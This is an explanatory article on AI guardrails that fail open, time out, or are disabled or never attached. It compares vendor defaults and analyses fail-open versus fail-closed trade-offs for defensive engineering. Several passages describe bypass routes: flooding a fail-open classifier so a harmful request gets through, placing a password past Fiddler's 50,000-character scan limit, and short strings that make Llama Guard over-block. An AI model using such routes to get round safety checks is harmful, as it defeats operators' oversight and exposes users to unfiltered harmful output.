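# AI guardrails that fail open, are switched off or were never deployed

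## What does it mean for an AI guardrail to be unavailable?

An AI guardrail is a check, separate from an AI model, that can block, alter or flag what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it does when it controls other software. Many guardrails are classifiers, usually smaller machine learning models that score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots add guardrails because training a model to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails, and a separate check may catch what the training missed. A guardrail is unavailable when a harmful request arrives and the guardrail either does not run on it or runs but cannot enforce its result. A guardrail that gives the wrong result has a different defect and needs different repairs.

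### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for instructions for making explosives. An input classifier first gives the request a score. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the service returns a refusal and doesn't send the request to the main model, the large language model that writes the answers. Otherwise, the main model receives the request. It may decline, because its developer trained it to. If it writes the instructions anyway, an output classifier checks them before the user sees them, and the service can replace them with a stock refusal.

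The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this arrangement with a request about explosives. It describes keeping the checks separate from the model as an advantage because operators can deploy them more flexibly. The separation also means that the model can keep answering when the checks are gone. Commercial services use this arrangement too. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI models, for example, describes a filtering system that runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers.

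Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that attackers craft to get round a model's safety training), write the guardrail as a function that takes a text and returns either "allow" or "block". On their definition an attack succeeds when

Assess(guardrail, text) = allow **and** Judge(response, harmful goal) = true.

The text is the prompt or the response, depending on where the guardrail sits, and Judge is a classifier that decides whether the response serves the attacker's goal. So a harmful answer gets through only if the model and the guardrail both fail. This works well when the guardrail runs, but a classifier that crashes or takes too long returns neither of the function's two possible values. The outcome then depends on how the calling code handles a request that has no verdict.

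### The same request as a bow-tie

Engineers in the oil and chemical industries had a vocabulary for missing protection long before chatbots existed, and much of that vocabulary is based on a diagram called the bow-tie. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) traces the diagram to the chemical company ICI and some Australian courses in the 1980s, and says it became popular after the inquiry into the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which American chemical engineers set up after the Bhopal disaster, defines the diagram's parts. The threats, on the left, are events that could cause a loss of control. The loss of control, which engineers also call the "top event", is in the middle, and the consequences, meaning the harm itself,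 are on the right. The lines between them carry barriers, which are any measures meant to stop a threat from becoming a loss of control, or a loss of control from becoming harm.

For the explosives request, the threat is a person asking for the instructions. The loss of control occurs when the model writes them, and the consequence is that the person builds a device and injures someone. The input classifier and the model's trained refusal are barriers on the left, and the output classifier is a barrier on the right. The trained refusal is not a guardrail, because it is part of the model.

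The middle point of the bow-tie could be placed elsewhere. McCulloch (2017), in *Learning from Incidents*, calls its placement "to a large extent a subjective and pragmatic choice". If the loss of control were placed at the moment the text reached the user, the output classifier would move to the left. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) puts output filtering on the right in its example of a model that gives out information on bioweapons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws a much larger bow-tie, with people losing control of a powerful AI agent at the centre and internationally coordinated shutdown among the barriers on the right. The choice of centre changes which side a barrier is on, but not whether the barrier was working.

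Manton and colleagues insist that a missing barrier is never itself a threat. In their example, a car with failed brakes is in no danger while it stands in a garage, and the threat is driving at speed. Similarly, a model with a broken classifier produces a bomb recipe only if someone asks for one and the model answers. Each occasion that calls for the barrier, such as a harmful request, is a demand. A chatbot can handle a million harmless questions without a single demand on its broken classifier, which is one reason nobody may notice the fault. This is also why hours of downtime are a poor measure of the loss. An hour's outage does no harm if no harmful request arrives during it, but a great deal if an attacker has learned how to cause it.

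### Was it there, and did it judge correctly?

*Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) reviewed how different industries use the term "safety barrier", found no common vocabulary, and proposed several attributes for describing how well a barrier performs. The two that matter most for guardrails are "functionality/effectiveness", which is the barrier's ability to do its job under given conditions, and "reliability/availability", which is its ability to do so when needed. In Sklet's example, an emergency shutdown valve on a pipe closes but leaks a little inside. The leak makes the valve less effective but doesn't change the probability that it closes on demand.

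A guardrail's availability is the share of demands on which it runs and can enforce its verdict. Its effectiveness is the share of those demands that it stops. Sklet also lists response time as an attribute. For a guardrail, response time is part of availability, because a correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the service has stopped waiting.

Industrial standards quantify availability. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Level of confidence of a safety barrier* defines that level as a probability of failure on demand. It distinguishes a "design" level, which assumes that the barrier stays as good as on the day it was installed, from an "operational" level. Sklet explains that the operational level takes into account how well the organisation manages its barriers and may be lower. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, sets four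 bands for this probability. The loosest allows failure on between one in 100 and one in 10 demands, and the strictest on no more than one in 10,000.

Published tests of AI guardrails mostly measure effectiveness rather than availability. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on a curated set of violations. It flagged 85% of them and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the attacks, with 10% false blocks. The drop from 85% to 54% is a real weakness, but only in effectiveness. A classifier with either score can't stop a request it never receives. The "Pass Guardrail Rate" that Wang and colleagues use has the same limit because it counts attacks that a guardrail classified as safe, which leaves no obvious way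 to count a check that returned no verdict.

### Three cases with one harmful answer

In each of the following three invented cases, a user asks for explosives instructions, the model writes them, and the user receives them. The barrier we are considering is the output classifier.

In the first case, the user is on the company's mobile app. The classifier gives the instructions a harm score of 0.2, which is below the operator's blocking threshold of 0.5, so the app displays them. In the second case, the app sends the same instructions to the same classifier during a busy hour. After two seconds without a verdict, the app stops waiting and displays them. In the third case, the user is a developer who reaches the model through a programming interface that the company opened last month, and nobody attached the classifier to it.

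| | Misjudged | Timed out | Never attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the text go to the classifier? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Safe | None | None |
| What fell short | Effectiveness | Availability | Availability |
| What could have stopped the text | A better classifier or a lower threshold | More capacity, a longer wait, or a rule that blocks when there is no verdict | Attaching the classifier to the interface |

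A better classifier would help only with the misjudged text. Retraining would not fix the developer's interface, and it could make the timeouts worse if the improved classifier were larger and slower. But neither the person who received the instructions nor a journalist with a screenshot could tell the cases apart.

According to CCPS, a barrier that has to act, unlike a wall, must contain three elements: detect, decide and act. In a chemical plant these might be a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. In the chatbot, the text arrives at the classifier, the classifier scores it, and the service blocks it or lets it pass. These elements show where each case failed. On the developer's interface nothing detected the text, and in the busy hour nothing decided in time. With the misjudged text, every element worked as its builders intended, but the decision was wrong. Some other guardrails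 detect and decide but have no means of acting on the decision, and these count as unavailable however good their decisions are.

Accident investigators have asked similar questions for decades. Sklet cites a US Department of Energy workbook that sorts barriers into those in place (and how they performed), those in place but not used, and those required but not in place. The misjudged text fits the first category, and the developer's interface fits the third if the company's rules required a classifier there. The timeout is harder to place, because the app did use the classifier but got nothing back. More formal lists of barrier states exist for recording such cases.

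### Names for the gaps

A guardrail that gives no verdict on a request fails open if the request goes through and fails closed if the request is blocked. The app in the busy hour failed open. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes failing open and says it usually results from wanting a product to keep working in order to limit support costs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of developers' prompts to coding agents and fails closed. It blocks the prompt after a timeout, a network error or an unreadable answer from the classifier, on the reasoning that leaked data cannot be recovered, while a wrongly blocked developer is only inconvenienced.

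A guardrail that fails closed is still unavailable. It gives no verdict on the request, and the calling code blocks all text during the outage, whether harmful or harmless. The term can be confusing because software engineers normally use "availability" for the service as a whole. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety gate for robots controlled by language models, warns that failing closed can reduce availability, meaning the robot's ability to continue its mission. The gate's design therefore allows a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for human help, under a separate policy.

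A timeout is a fault in a guardrail that is otherwise in service, but a guardrail can also be unavailable because people disabled it or never deployed it. A disabled guardrail was in service until somebody switched it off for some or all traffic. An undeployed guardrail is one that a company specified, promised or used elsewhere but never activated on the route in question. Manton and colleagues describe two fuel depot accidents that show a similar difference. At Buncefield in England, in December 2005, a switch should have cut off the flow to an overfull tank, but staff had taken it out of service for maintenance some months earlier and had not put it back correctly. Caribbean Petroleum, where the other accident happened in October 2009, had never had such a switch. McCulloch calls a barrier "failed" if it once worked and was then turned off, and "missing" if it was never activated.

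A surface is a route by which people or programs reach a model. The mobile app and the developer's interface are two surfaces of one service. A file upload, a regional version or an internal test system would also be a surface. Coverage is the share of demands that arrive through surfaces where the guardrail is deployed, and availability cannot exceed it. If a fifth of harmful requests come through an interface with no classifier, the classifier's availability is at most 80%, however reliably it runs elsewhere. Gaps in coverage can be deliberate and public. For example, Microsoft states that its content filtering does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

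Older engineering usage is slightly different. Sklet treats the number and location of gas detectors as factors in their effectiveness, and defines reliability as the probability of a signal once gas reaches them. A surface without a classifier is like a room without a detector, so Sklet would probably count it under effectiveness. For AI services it makes more sense to count it under availability, because no improvement in the classifier's judgement would cover that surface.

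The term "fail-safe" is best avoided because it has two conflicting meanings. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) calls them "opposing design alternatives": a system that breaks either stays secure, even if something gets damaged, or protects data, property and life, even if security suffers. Door locks follow the second meaning. In NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin on research buildings, a fail-safe lock is unlocked when the power goes out. MITRE uses "failing safe" in the first sense, as the opposite of failing open. An engineer who reports that a guardrail "fails safe" might therefore mean that harmful requests get through when it breaks, or that they do not. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are clearer because they specify what happens to the request.

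## What happens when a guardrail times out or returns an error?

When a guardrail times out or returns an error, some products let the request through, others block it, and at least one does either, depending on which of its parts failed. Operators can often change this behaviour, but the vendor's default applies unless they do.

### From the gateway to the classifier and back

Companies often put a program called a gateway between their applications and the AI models they use. The gateway receives each request, forwards it to a model and passes back the answer, so it is a convenient place to attach a guardrail. LiteLLM is one gateway, and the company Fiddler makes a guardrail that plugs into it. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes step by step how the two handle a request.

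The guardrail checks for personal information, such as phone numbers, and secrets, such as passwords. When a user's message reaches the LiteLLM gateway, LiteLLM sends the text to Fiddler's server, which passes it to detection models. If they detect nothing, the server returns NONE and LiteLLM forwards the message to the main model. If they detect something, the server either returns BLOCKED, and the user gets an error, or returns a copy with the sensitive parts removed, which LiteLLM forwards instead.

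The operator sets a deadline for the server's whole check, which is 12 seconds by default and 60 at most. Within that deadline, the server has three seconds to connect to its detection models and ten to read their response. If time runs out, the check ends without a verdict.

Fiddler's server has no reply that means "no verdict", though. When a check fails, it sends one of its ordinary replies, depending on the `failure_mode` setting. On "open" it returns NONE, as it would for a clean message, and on "closed" it returns BLOCKED. Both replies have HTTP status code 200, which means the request succeeded. Fiddler logs the failed check, but LiteLLM can't distinguish a message that passed the check from one that was never checked, so it couldn't apply a stricter rule of its own even if the operator wanted one.

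A guardrail can run before, after or alongside the main model. Running the two together saves time, because the main model writes its answer during the check and the gateway holds it only until the check finishes. But if the check is slow, the user has to wait for an answer that is already finished, so operators may be tempted to set a short deadline. Streamed answers are harder to handle, because users may read the text before a late check is done.

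### Why verdicts go missing under load

Guardrail classifiers run on servers and can run out of capacity just as the main model can. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* argues that most teams monitor their main model carefully but treat the guardrail like a configuration file. It gives typical response times of 15 to 40 milliseconds for a lightweight jailbreak detector and under 90 milliseconds for a dedicated moderation classifier. A guard with 8 billion parameters, such as the larger version of Llama Guard, is slower and less predictable because it generates its verdict the way a chatbot generates an answer, with the same queues and slow starts.

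According to a post on tianpan.co, teams usually give the guardrail a fraction of the main model's capacity, so a surge in traffic overwhelms the guardrail first. An exhausted quota, a memory shortage or a faulty update can also stop it. The post has no figures for how often guardrails fail to return a verdict, but a simple calculation shows how a small overload could prevent nearly all verdicts.

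Suppose a classifier can score 100 texts a second, the gateway waits two seconds for each verdict, and traffic rises to 120 texts a second. The queue grows by 20 texts every second. After ten seconds it holds 200, so a new text waits two seconds for its turn and misses the deadline. If the classifier keeps scoring texts that have already timed out, every later verdict also comes too late, and a 20% overload removes all of the protection. If the classifier discards expired texts instead, only about one text in six goes without a verdict.

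Recovery can also be slow. If the surge lasts a minute and the classifier discards nothing, the queue reaches 1,200 texts. When traffic drops to 90 a second, the classifier shortens the queue by only ten texts a second, so verdicts take another 100 seconds to start arriving in time again. Operators who run several guardrails lose more verdicts. If three independent checks each miss 1% of requests, about 3% of requests are missing at least one verdict.

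These failures can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause them. If a guardrail fails open, an attacker can get past it by flooding it with long, harmless requests and sending a harmful one while the queue is full.

A single long request can get text past Fiddler's guardrail. By default, the guardrail scans 50,000 characters per request. In open mode, it skips ordinary text beyond that limit and lets the request proceed. If a developer pasted in a log file with a password past the limit, the password would reach the model unscanned.

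### What products do by default

Microsoft's filter for its Azure models fails open. *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The customer's application receives the text with status code 200 and in mostly the same format as a normal answer, but the reply's filter results contain an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

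Microsoft advises customers to check for that object. An application that does so can withhold the text, which in effect gives the customer a guardrail that fails closed. Without the check, the application will display the text like any other. When a working filter blocks a prompt, it produces an error with code 400, which a programmer will probably notice on the first day of testing. But the programmer may never see an unfiltered answer during testing, because it appears only when the filter isn't working.

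OpenAI publishes Guardrails, a library of checks that developers can add to their applications. According to the library's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail fails to execute, the application by default continues and receives `tripwire_triggered=False`. A tripwire is the library's signal that a guardrail has found a violation, so the application receives the same value whether the check failed to run or ran and found no violation. This makes the failure harder to notice.

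OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. A guardrail with a misspelt model name will fail on every request until someone corrects it, while the application appears to work normally. A classifier that times out during a busy hour, by contrast, will probably recover by itself.

OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". The stricter alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error that stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. An operator who understood "fail-safe" in its security sense would think the guardrail blocks requests when it breaks.

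Google made the opposite choice for a guardrail in its customer-service products. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* describes a check in which a language model judges whether a customer's input is safe. If that model returns an error, the guardrail blocks, unless the developer has set `fail_open` to true. If a company replaces Google's standard policy with its own, the guardrail follows the `fail_open` value in the company's policy and ignores the original one. A developer who had set the original value to "false" would therefore need to check the value in the new policy.

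Fiddler's guardrail has two failure settings with opposite defaults. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server, it by default blocks the request. If it reaches the server but the detection models behind it have timed out, the `failure_mode` setting applies, and its default, "open", lets the request through unchecked. Fiddler says it keeps this default for backward compatibility and recommends "closed" for security-sensitive deployments. Its sample configuration sets "closed", but an operator who leaves out that line gets the open default.

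LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* covers another company's guardrail for the same gateway. A single setting controls what happens when the gateway can't reach the guardrail or gets an invalid reply from it, and the default is to block. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes DefenseClaw, which checks the prompts and actions of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on a developer's machine). DefenseClaw fails open by default and prints a warning.

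| Product | Default when there is no verdict | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure content filter | Lets the text through and adds an error object | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Guardrails library | Continues and reports no violation | February 2026 |
| Google Cloud, prompt security guardrail | Blocks | April 2026 |
| Fiddler, server unreachable | Blocks | July 2026 |
| Fiddler, internal check fails | Lets the text through and logs the failure | July 2026 |
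| LiteLLM, Vigil Guard | Blocks | Undated |
| Cisco, DefenseClaw | Allows the action and prints a warning | May 2026 |

A vendor can reverse a default in any new release, so an operator should check the documentation for the version in use. Better still, the operator can disconnect the classifier in a test environment, send a request and see what comes back.

### The case for failing closed

Security engineers have long regarded failing open as a design fault. MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness, *CWE-636*, uses a network switch as its example. A switch normally uses a table of addresses to send data only to the machine that should receive it. When the table overflows, as it may during an attack, some switches start sending all data to every machine, including the attacker's. Flooding a classifier until the gateway times out is the same kind of attack, because it gets past the protection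 by overloading it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless something explicitly permits it. A guardrail that fails closed follows this principle, because a request needs an "allow" verdict to proceed. If the guardrail fails open, any request that isn't blocked proceeds, including every request the classifier couldn't check because it timed out or returned an error.

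Failing closed also makes faults visible. When a broken guardrail causes a chatbot to refuse every question, users complain and somebody investigates. If the chatbot keeps answering instead, most users notice no difference, and the fault may last for months. MITRE similarly warns that failing open gives administrators "a false sense of security".

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the list for which the organisation OWASP is known, has a new category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which covers 24 weaknesses and mentions failing open by name. *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), a summary by the security company Secure Code Warrior, explains that the category covers failing to prevent an unusual situation, failing to notice it and responding badly to it. A guardrail could fail in all three ways if it had too little capacity and reported missing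 verdicts as clean, and the gateway then let the text through.

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists CWE-636 along with some ordinary programming mistakes that can make a system fail open unintentionally. One is detecting an error and taking no action. Another is not checking a function's return value. An application makes much the same mistake if it shows Microsoft's unfiltered text without checking for the error object.

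The case for blocking requests when a check fails is strong for software that controls access to private data. Without a password check, anyone can read the data. But a chatbot that loses its classifier keeps some protection because its main model has had some training to refuse. Also, nearly everyone who asks a chatbot a question during an outage has a legitimate reason to ask.

### The case for failing open

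tianpan.co describes an outage in which the main model works perfectly all night, yet every user request fails for forty minutes. The safety classifier has timed out, and a piece of error-handling code has turned each timeout into a refusal. The post presents this as a common pattern and names no company, so it is better to treat it as an illustration than as a documented case.

However, the arithmetic behind it is sound. When a guardrail fails closed, the service works only if the main model and the guardrail both work. Suppose the main model is up 99.9% of the time and the guardrail 99%, and that their faults are independent. Users would lose the service for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month without the guardrail and nearly eight hours with it.

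*Your request contains invalid content filter policy* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, may show something similar in a real service. A customer began to receive an error message that a valid filter policy was needed, and asked what had changed. In April 2026 a moderator from Microsoft's external staff said that replacing the content filters had solved the problem for one customer, and offered this as a workaround "to reduce down time". The moderator had also asked for more details to investigate, so the thread doesn't establish the cause. Still, it suggests that a service can fail open when its filter is slow but reject requests when the filter's configuration is invalid.

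If a guardrail fails closed, an attacker can shut down the service by flooding the guardrail with traffic, the same attack that would get them past one that fails open. This may take much less traffic than overloading the main model, because the guardrail may have much less capacity. The attacker gets no harmful answers this way, but the service stops working for everyone else.

tianpan.co supports this point with research from a security workshop. According to the post, the researchers found strings of about 30 characters that caused Llama Guard 3 to block more than 97% of the requests containing them. An attacker who hid such a string in a shared prompt template could deny service to everyone who used the template. But this is a weak argument for failing open. In the attack the classifier runs and returns a verdict of "block", which happens to be wrong. A service with a fail-open guardrail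 would obey that verdict too, so the attack exploits poor effectiveness and the operator can't prevent it by changing the failure setting.

Refusals can also do harm. A chatbot that refuses everything during an outage will turn away someone asking about stroke symptoms as well as someone asking about explosives. For a robot or a factory controller, stopping halfway through a movement may be more dangerous than finishing it.

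### Which costs more?

The choice depends on how harmful the worst requests are, how many of them arrive during an outage and how much a wrongful refusal costs. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful while the guardrail is down, and let *c* be the chance that the main model complies with one of them. If *H* is the cost of a harmful answer and *B* is the cost of refusing a harmless request, then failing closed is the better choice when

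*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the main model complies with one in ten of those. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least about a million times as bad as a refused question. That is easy to believe if the answer would help someone make a biological weapon, but absurd if it only contains a swear word.

The weak point in this calculation is *p*, the share of requests that are harmful. Operators can estimate it from ordinary traffic, but traffic during an outage may be different. If attackers learn that the guardrail is down, or have brought it down themselves, *p* could rise to one in 100. The ratio needed to justify failing closed would then fall from a million to about a thousand. An operator who expects determined attackers should therefore give little weight to how rare harmful requests are on a normal day.

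This is also why a single setting for a whole company makes little sense. tianpan.co recommends deciding separately for each surface and writing down the reasons. The post suggests that a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches accidental secrets might reasonably fail open for ten minutes, while a chat product with children among its users should not. The coding example is debatable, since *PolicyGuard*, discussed earlier, also protects coding prompts but fails closed because nobody can recover a leaked secret. Either choice could be right, depending on what a company's developers paste into prompts.

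### Between open and closed

An operator has options besides answering everything or refusing everything, such as having the gateway retry the guardrail. A retry works well after a brief network fault, because the second attempt will probably succeed, but it makes an overload worse.

In the earlier example, traffic had dropped to 90 texts a second and the classifier needed 100 seconds to catch up. If the gateway retries each late text once, those 90 texts become 180 requests a second, but the classifier can handle only 100. The queue never clears, even though the surge that caused it is over. It is safer to retry only after connection errors and to fit both attempts within the original deadline. For work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising documents overnight, the gateway can hold the text until the classifier recovers.

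A fallback check that needs less compute is more promising. tianpan.co suggests simple pattern matching, stored verdicts for prompts the classifier has seen before, or a smaller classifier on the company's own machines. Meta publishes Llama Guard in versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, so an operator could normally run the large one and use the small one when the large one is late.

How well a fallback works depends on the harm. Pattern matching can find many passwords and access keys, because they often have a recognisable format. It would be poor at spotting a request for explosives phrased as a chemistry question. Stored verdicts help with common prompts but not with an attacker who rewords each attempt. In general, a fallback gives every request a verdict, but more of the verdicts are wrong. That is usually a good trade-off, though tianpan.co reports no test of it.

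The fallback also needs to keep working through whatever stopped the main classifier. If both run on the same overloaded servers, they will probably fail together. To protect against failing open, MITRE recommends dividing up resources and components so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the whole product. The operator still has to decide what happens if the fallback returns no verdict, but that should be rare enough to make failing closed acceptable.

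For AI agents, the gateway could let the model keep producing text but block its tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, for example to send an email or delete a file. Fiddler does this in one situation, when a request exceeds the length limit in open mode. The guardrail then lets unscanned ordinary text through but always blocks unscanned text in a tool call. Fiddler describes no such exception for a timeout in open mode, where the request proceeds.

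Developers could adapt a mechanism in OpenAI's library for the same purpose. When a check finds a violation in a tool call, the library by default blocks that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. OpenAI describes this for violations, not for checks that return no verdict, but it shows that one action can be blocked without ending the conversation.

Withholding actions makes sense when the main danger is what an agent might do, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing dangerous text, such as instructions for making explosives. An operator whose agent can answer dangerous questions would also need a fallback classifier for the text.

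*AuthGuard-R* takes the opposite approach, stopping everything and then allowing a few actions. Its gate checks each action a robot proposes against a mission signed by an authorised person. The gate rejects the action if the mission has expired, the information about the robot's position is out of date or the checking software has an error. If the gate, the clock or the network is unavailable, the robot may still take its emergency actions under narrow conditions. Besides stopping and calling for help, these can include releasing dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position.

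The design includes a warning that the robot's controller must not carry out the language model's raw instructions merely because the gate has crashed. Engineers should build the gate into the only path between the model and the motors, so that a crash cuts the path. The warning applies to other guardrails too. A chatbot gateway that is set to call the model directly if the classifier fails has the bypass that this design is meant to exclude.

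The experiments in *AuthGuard-R* don't test the emergency actions. In 240 attack trials, the language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions and the gate rejected them all. The gate was working throughout, so it is unclear how well the robot would behave without it. Some of the emergency actions also depend on information that may be missing in an emergency. For example, a robot can't return to a safe position if it doesn't know where it is, though it can still stop.

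A chatbot could have a modest equivalent. When the gateway has no verdict and must refuse, it could send a fixed message that explains the outage and gives the numbers of emergency services and crisis lines. The message would not need to be classified because the company wrote it in advance. This would not help most users, but it would reduce the harm to those for whom a bare refusal is most dangerous.

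### Cisco's advice by type of deployment

Cisco gives unusually specific advice on when DefenseClaw should fail open or closed. The product installs small scripts called hooks in a coding agent. Before the agent uses a tool, the hook checks with DefenseClaw's gateway whether that use is allowed. Cisco separates two kinds of fault. In a transport failure, the hook can't reach the gateway, or the gateway returns a server error. In a response failure, the gateway returns a response that the hook can't use, perhaps because it contains no decision.

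| Deployment | Response failure | Transport failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Allow | Allow |
| Automated build system | Allow | Allow |
| Production for one customer, best effort | Allow | Allow |
| Production for one customer, strict | Block | Allow |
| Regulated service for several customers | Block | Block |

Cisco reasons that a gateway may be unreachable only because it is restarting, and that disabling a developer's tools for this is worse than "a brief observability gap". That phrase understates the loss, because the hook is partly there to block dangerous actions, and during the gap an agent can take one that DefenseClaw would have stopped. The risk may be acceptable when a developer is watching the agent on a laptop, but on a build system, which compiles and tests code automatically, there may be nobody to read the warning.

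Cisco sees an unusable reply differently, because it probably means that someone has misconfigured the system. Blocking makes such a mistake "impossible to ignore". This is a good reason to fail closed, since a configuration error won't go away when traffic drops. Yet Cisco recommends failing open on response failures for three of the five deployments, where a lasting configuration error could leave the agent unprotected, with only warnings and log entries to reveal it.

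The "strict" production setting also has a large gap, because it still allows actions when the gateway is down. An attacker who could crash the gateway would bypass it without having to produce an unusable reply. Only the setting for regulated services prevents this. Cisco acknowledges that, under that setting, even a short restart will stop the agent, so the operator needs monitoring that alerts a person as soon as the gateway goes down.

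DefenseClaw's configuration has older fields, such as `claude_code.fail_mode`, that default to "closed", but the hooks don't read them. An administrator could see or enter "closed" in the configuration file, and the hooks would still allow every action for which they had no verdict.

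## How can a guardrail be switched on and still not protect?

A guardrail can be enabled and running normally and still stop nothing. Its verdict may never reach the code that blocks requests, the harmful text may never reach the guardrail, or the check may finish after the user has read the answer. Operators may also set a guardrail only to record violations, or forget to attach it to any traffic. These gaps are harder to notice than a timeout or an error because the service appears to be working.

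### Verdicts that never reach the decision

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, includes a check that searches a model's answers for forbidden text patterns. In one version, the check found a match and returned `is_match=true`, but the toolkit let the answer through because the code lacked an instruction to block matching answers. Once the developers added that instruction, the toolkit blocked the same text.

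In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced this fault and 17 others in frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build applications on language models. Frameworks change often, and a new version may put a tool call in a different field, accept images as well as text, or deliver an answer in pieces. The guardrail still runs afterward, but it may be reading a field that is now empty.

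Liao looked for these faults in public records of software repairs. For each candidate, Liao ran the versions from just before and just after the repair, and planted a canary in both. A canary is a harmless marker that the guardrail should catch, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a fake password. It must appear only in the part of the data that the repair affected, because if it were also in the ordinary message text, the guardrail might catch it there and the faulty version would pass the test.

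Each test checks whether the guardrail received the canary and, if the guardrail is supposed to act, whether it did. The faulty version of NeMo passes the first check and fails the second, so a test that checked only detection would have missed the fault.

Liao counted a case only if the older version missed the canary and the repaired version caught it. Liao also required evidence, such as an existing test or a developer discussion, that the guardrail was meant to cover that content. The collection excludes versions that crashed or blocked the request, so it contains only silent failures.

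The 18 cases come from 11 groups of projects, written in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. Four are from LiteLLM, the gateway discussed earlier, more than from any other project. Liao sorts the cases into four families by where the path from evidence to decision first breaks.

| Family | What breaks | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The content, or a label it needs, is not where the guardrail looks | 5 | An analyser matched a forbidden tool call inside a message, then discarded the match because only the outer message had the label "pending" |
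| Adapter | A positive result does not lead to an action | 5 | NeMo's pattern check |
| Authority | Two fields describe the same event differently, and the guardrail reads the wrong one | 4 | The structured data contains a tool call, but the accompanying text looks harmless |
| Surface | The framework adds a kind of input or output that the check does not cover | 4 | The framework adds images to the request after the check |

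Fourteen of the 18 faults affected a point where the software should have enforced a rule. In five of these, the faulty version let through content that the repaired version blocks or rewrites. In three, a tool or task continued when it should have stopped, for example to wait for a person's approval. In the other six, a safety rule, limit or hook that the developers had configured did not take effect. The remaining four faults are less serious. Three kept evidence from reaching an evaluator or a safety prompt, and one kept it from reaching a monitoring channel.

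Liao also distinguishes nine cases in which a guardrail that should already have covered the content had a fault from eight in which developers extended an existing policy to a new kind of content. One case fits neither group. The nine faults all affected enforcement, and they are stronger evidence that a guardrail can appear to work while disconnected than the other eight cases, which are closer to gaps in coverage.

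Developers' usual functional tests would probably not have found these faults. In five representative cases, Liao found that such tests passed on the faulty version. They check that the application still does its job, and it usually can without the guardrail.

The collection can't show how common the problem is, because Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, and every one is a fault that somebody had already found and repaired. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case. A later search through 300 recently closed change proposals found one confirmed case and three that are still under investigation. These repairs therefore seem to be a small share of all code changes, but that is little evidence about faults nobody has found. The study also doesn't measure how many live applications ran the faulty versions, or establish that the guardrails had worked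 in some earlier version.

### Checks that finish too late

Many chatbots stream their answers, so the user sees each piece of text soon after the model writes it. A guardrail can check each piece before or after the user gets it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both settings for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In the default, synchronous mode, the guardrail scans one or more pieces before Bedrock sends them. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background. If the scan finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the rest of the answer, but the user keeps what has already arrived. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because Bedrock can't mask text it has already sent.

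OpenAI's Guardrails library has a similar option, called streaming mode. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, by default every check finishes before the user sees any of the answer. In streaming mode, checks on the user's message still run first, but checks on the answer run while the user reads it. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear", but it may last longer for some users, since a user can take a screenshot and a program can save each piece as it arrives.

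Microsoft's *Content streaming* states that Azure's "Asynchronous Filter" guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is perhaps 150 to 200 words, which is enough for a home address, a password or a short set of instructions. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter detects protected text and stops the stream, but the service has already sent the nearly 1,000 characters that the filter's result covers.

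Microsoft recommends that customers' applications remove such text from the user's screen. This is reasonable if the company controls the application and the user is not trying to keep the text, but it offers no protection against a user who writes their own software to receive the stream. In November 2023, Microsoft offered the asynchronous option only to approved customers with certain uses, such as summarising or writing code. The option is now available to all customers, according to Microsoft's newer documentation.

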